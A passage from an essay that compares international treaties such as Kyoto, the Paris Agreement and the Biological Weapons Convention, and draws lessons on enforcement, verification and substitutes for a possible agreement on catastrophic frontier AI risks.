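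Enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. According to YFile, York University's news site, enforcement means measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion, as distinct from complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. This finding counts against an AI convention that relied on reports and a conference of the parties. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through long legal processes, which fits the managerial view better.

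The synthesis has several limits as a guide to AI:

- It covers only treaties among more than two countries, as Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, make clear. The American–Soviet arms treaties, the closest precedents for a bilateral AI agreement, therefore fall outside it.
- Some fields had few usable studies. A result that is not statistically significant may mean that researchers lacked evidence, not that the treaty did nothing.
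- Governments may agree to strong enforcement mainly where they already want to cooperate. The enforcement would then get credit for their willingness.
- An average for a whole field can hide a success, such as the rule on tanker equipment.

Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. But monitors often apply stricter standards over time, so reported abuses can rise even if conduct has not worsened. The synthesis is decent evidence against assuming that treaties work by default, but weaker evidence about which AI design to choose.

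### Kyoto and Paris

Governments have tried two very different designs for limiting greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialised countries and the European Community binding targets, which together would cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of the shortfall.

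The United States signed but never ratified the protocol. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and its government said that staying would have meant buying about C$14 billion of emission credits. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but refused targets for the second period, which covered under 15% of world emissions. The penalty was weak in each case because it applied in the next period, and a government could avoid it by leaving or declining another target.

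Yet Kyoto's compliance record looks excellent. Every country that kept a target for the first period met it, counting credits bought abroad. Several had little to do because their heavy industry had collapsed with communism. World emissions still rose by roughly a third between 1990 and 2010, which makes Kyoto a strong example of the orchestra problem.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate pledge. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last, but the agreement doesn't legally oblige them to meet their pledges. Nearly every state joined. Only the United States has withdrawn, once in 2020 and again in January 2026.

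The pledges remain far too small. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compared them with the cuts needed to keep peak warming to about 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Six days later, another UN body published a separate count based on pledges from 154 countries responsible for 71% of emissions, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The two counts use different starting years and cover different countries, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

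| Count | Period | Pledged cut | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | 2025 to 2030 | 5–8% | 18% |
| UNEP | 2025 to 2035 | 11–15% | 45% |
| UN Climate Change | 2019 to 2035 | 6%, or 9% with conditional pledges | About 60% |

UNEP expects warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, so the pledges add only modestly to what governments are already doing. The Paris Agreement may have contributed to current policies, since projections a decade ago were higher, but cheaper solar panels and batteries also contributed.

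The American exit also improved one measure of compliance. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. UNEP estimated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its projections. Compliance with a treaty can therefore appear to improve when a large member leaves, even if the departure is worse for the climate.

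The Paris Agreement demands less of each country than the Kyoto Protocol did, but it covers almost all of them. For emissions, negotiators can trade the size of the cuts against the number of countries that make them. An agreement that makes countries with 25% of world emissions cut them by 20% reduces the total by 5%. One that covers 90% of emissions and cuts them by 5% reduces the total by 4.5%, almost as much.

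That arithmetic doesn't apply to AI. If parties with 90% of the world's AI compute keep to a cap, a single developer with part of the remaining 10% may still build the system they all fear. An agreement on catastrophic AI risks therefore needs demanding commitments from every state able to cause the harm. Pledges that each state chooses for itself, as under the Paris Agreement, would be a particularly poor way to secure them.

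### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 parties but no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The ban was shallow for the United States, which had already ended its offensive programme under President Nixon in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Soviet Union, for which the ban would have been deep, cheated. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, and its whole biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

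In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

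From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch determined cheats but would expose secrets about biological defence and commercial research. In December they proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement. Opponents of an AI treaty could make both objections with at least as much reason.

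In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on verification, compliance and other subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It had not agreed on a package by August 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how it would work. The next review conference is due no later than 2027, and decisions require consensus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that existing instruments, including the convention, already provide a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but that governments would probably find it hard to agree on new or expanded duties.

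Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention can say that no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists or justify a programme. This is a real benefit, but the State Department has in recent years accused both Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. The Soviet case is probably the worst precedent for an unverified AI ban, because a great power hid a forbidden programme in civilian institutes for about 15 years and faced almost no consequences.

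### Four conditions and frontier AI

Four conditions recur in the more successful cases: few actors matter, their activity is visible, states get an acceptable substitute for what they give up, and states can penalize violations themselves, through their own laws, trade or weapons, without waiting for a treaty body.

| Agreement | Few actors | Visible activity | Substitute | Outside penalty | Restraint |
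|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 ban on atmospheric tests | Yes | Yes | Underground tests | Rival resumes testing | Strong among parties |
| START | Yes | Mostly | Remaining weapons | Rival rearms | Strong |
| Montreal Protocol | Few main producers | Partly | New chemicals | Trade bans through national law | Strong |
| Tanker equipment rules | No | Yes | Separate tanks | Detention in port | Strong |
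| Kyoto | No | Mostly | Few at the time | Almost none | Weak |
| Paris | No | Mostly | Growing | Almost none | Modest |
| Biological Weapons Convention | At first | No | Nuclear weapons | Weak | Failed in the Soviet case |

Seven agreements, chosen because they are well known, cannot show which condition mattered most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. But the table suggests that no single condition is enough, since the Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

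Frontier AI meets the first condition for now, because a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most capable models. Small groups can often cooperate more deeply, and Downs and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they exclude states likely to cheat. An AI agreement could not exclude the United States or China without leaving out too many of the leading developers. The number of capable developers is also likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. Because companies train the models, the problem is more like cutting sulphur dioxide emissions than banning nuclear tests, where a government only had to restrain itself.

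AI meets the second condition only in part, since satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. But the comparison with biology may be slightly too pessimistic, because a large training run needs far more electricity and specialised equipment than a secret biological programme.

The lack of a good substitute is a more serious problem. Developers could keep using existing models and build specialised systems for medicine or engineering, which would preserve many of the civilian benefits. But a government that wants the most capable general system for its armed forces has no comparable alternative. The 1963 test ban was easier to accept because it allowed underground testing, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. An AI treaty that capped training but left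 developers free to gain the same abilities by other means could have a similar result.

Penalties outside the treaty exist for AI, but they work better against some states than others. Suppliers can deny chips to a small importer, much as banks put pressure on countries on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. The United States and China can retaliate against each other, but the threat of retaliation less reliably deters a single breach that brings a lasting lead. None of the seven agreements involved quite that danger. A few hidden warheads did not decide the Cold War, and several years of illegal CFC production delayed the ozone layer's recovery without preventing it.
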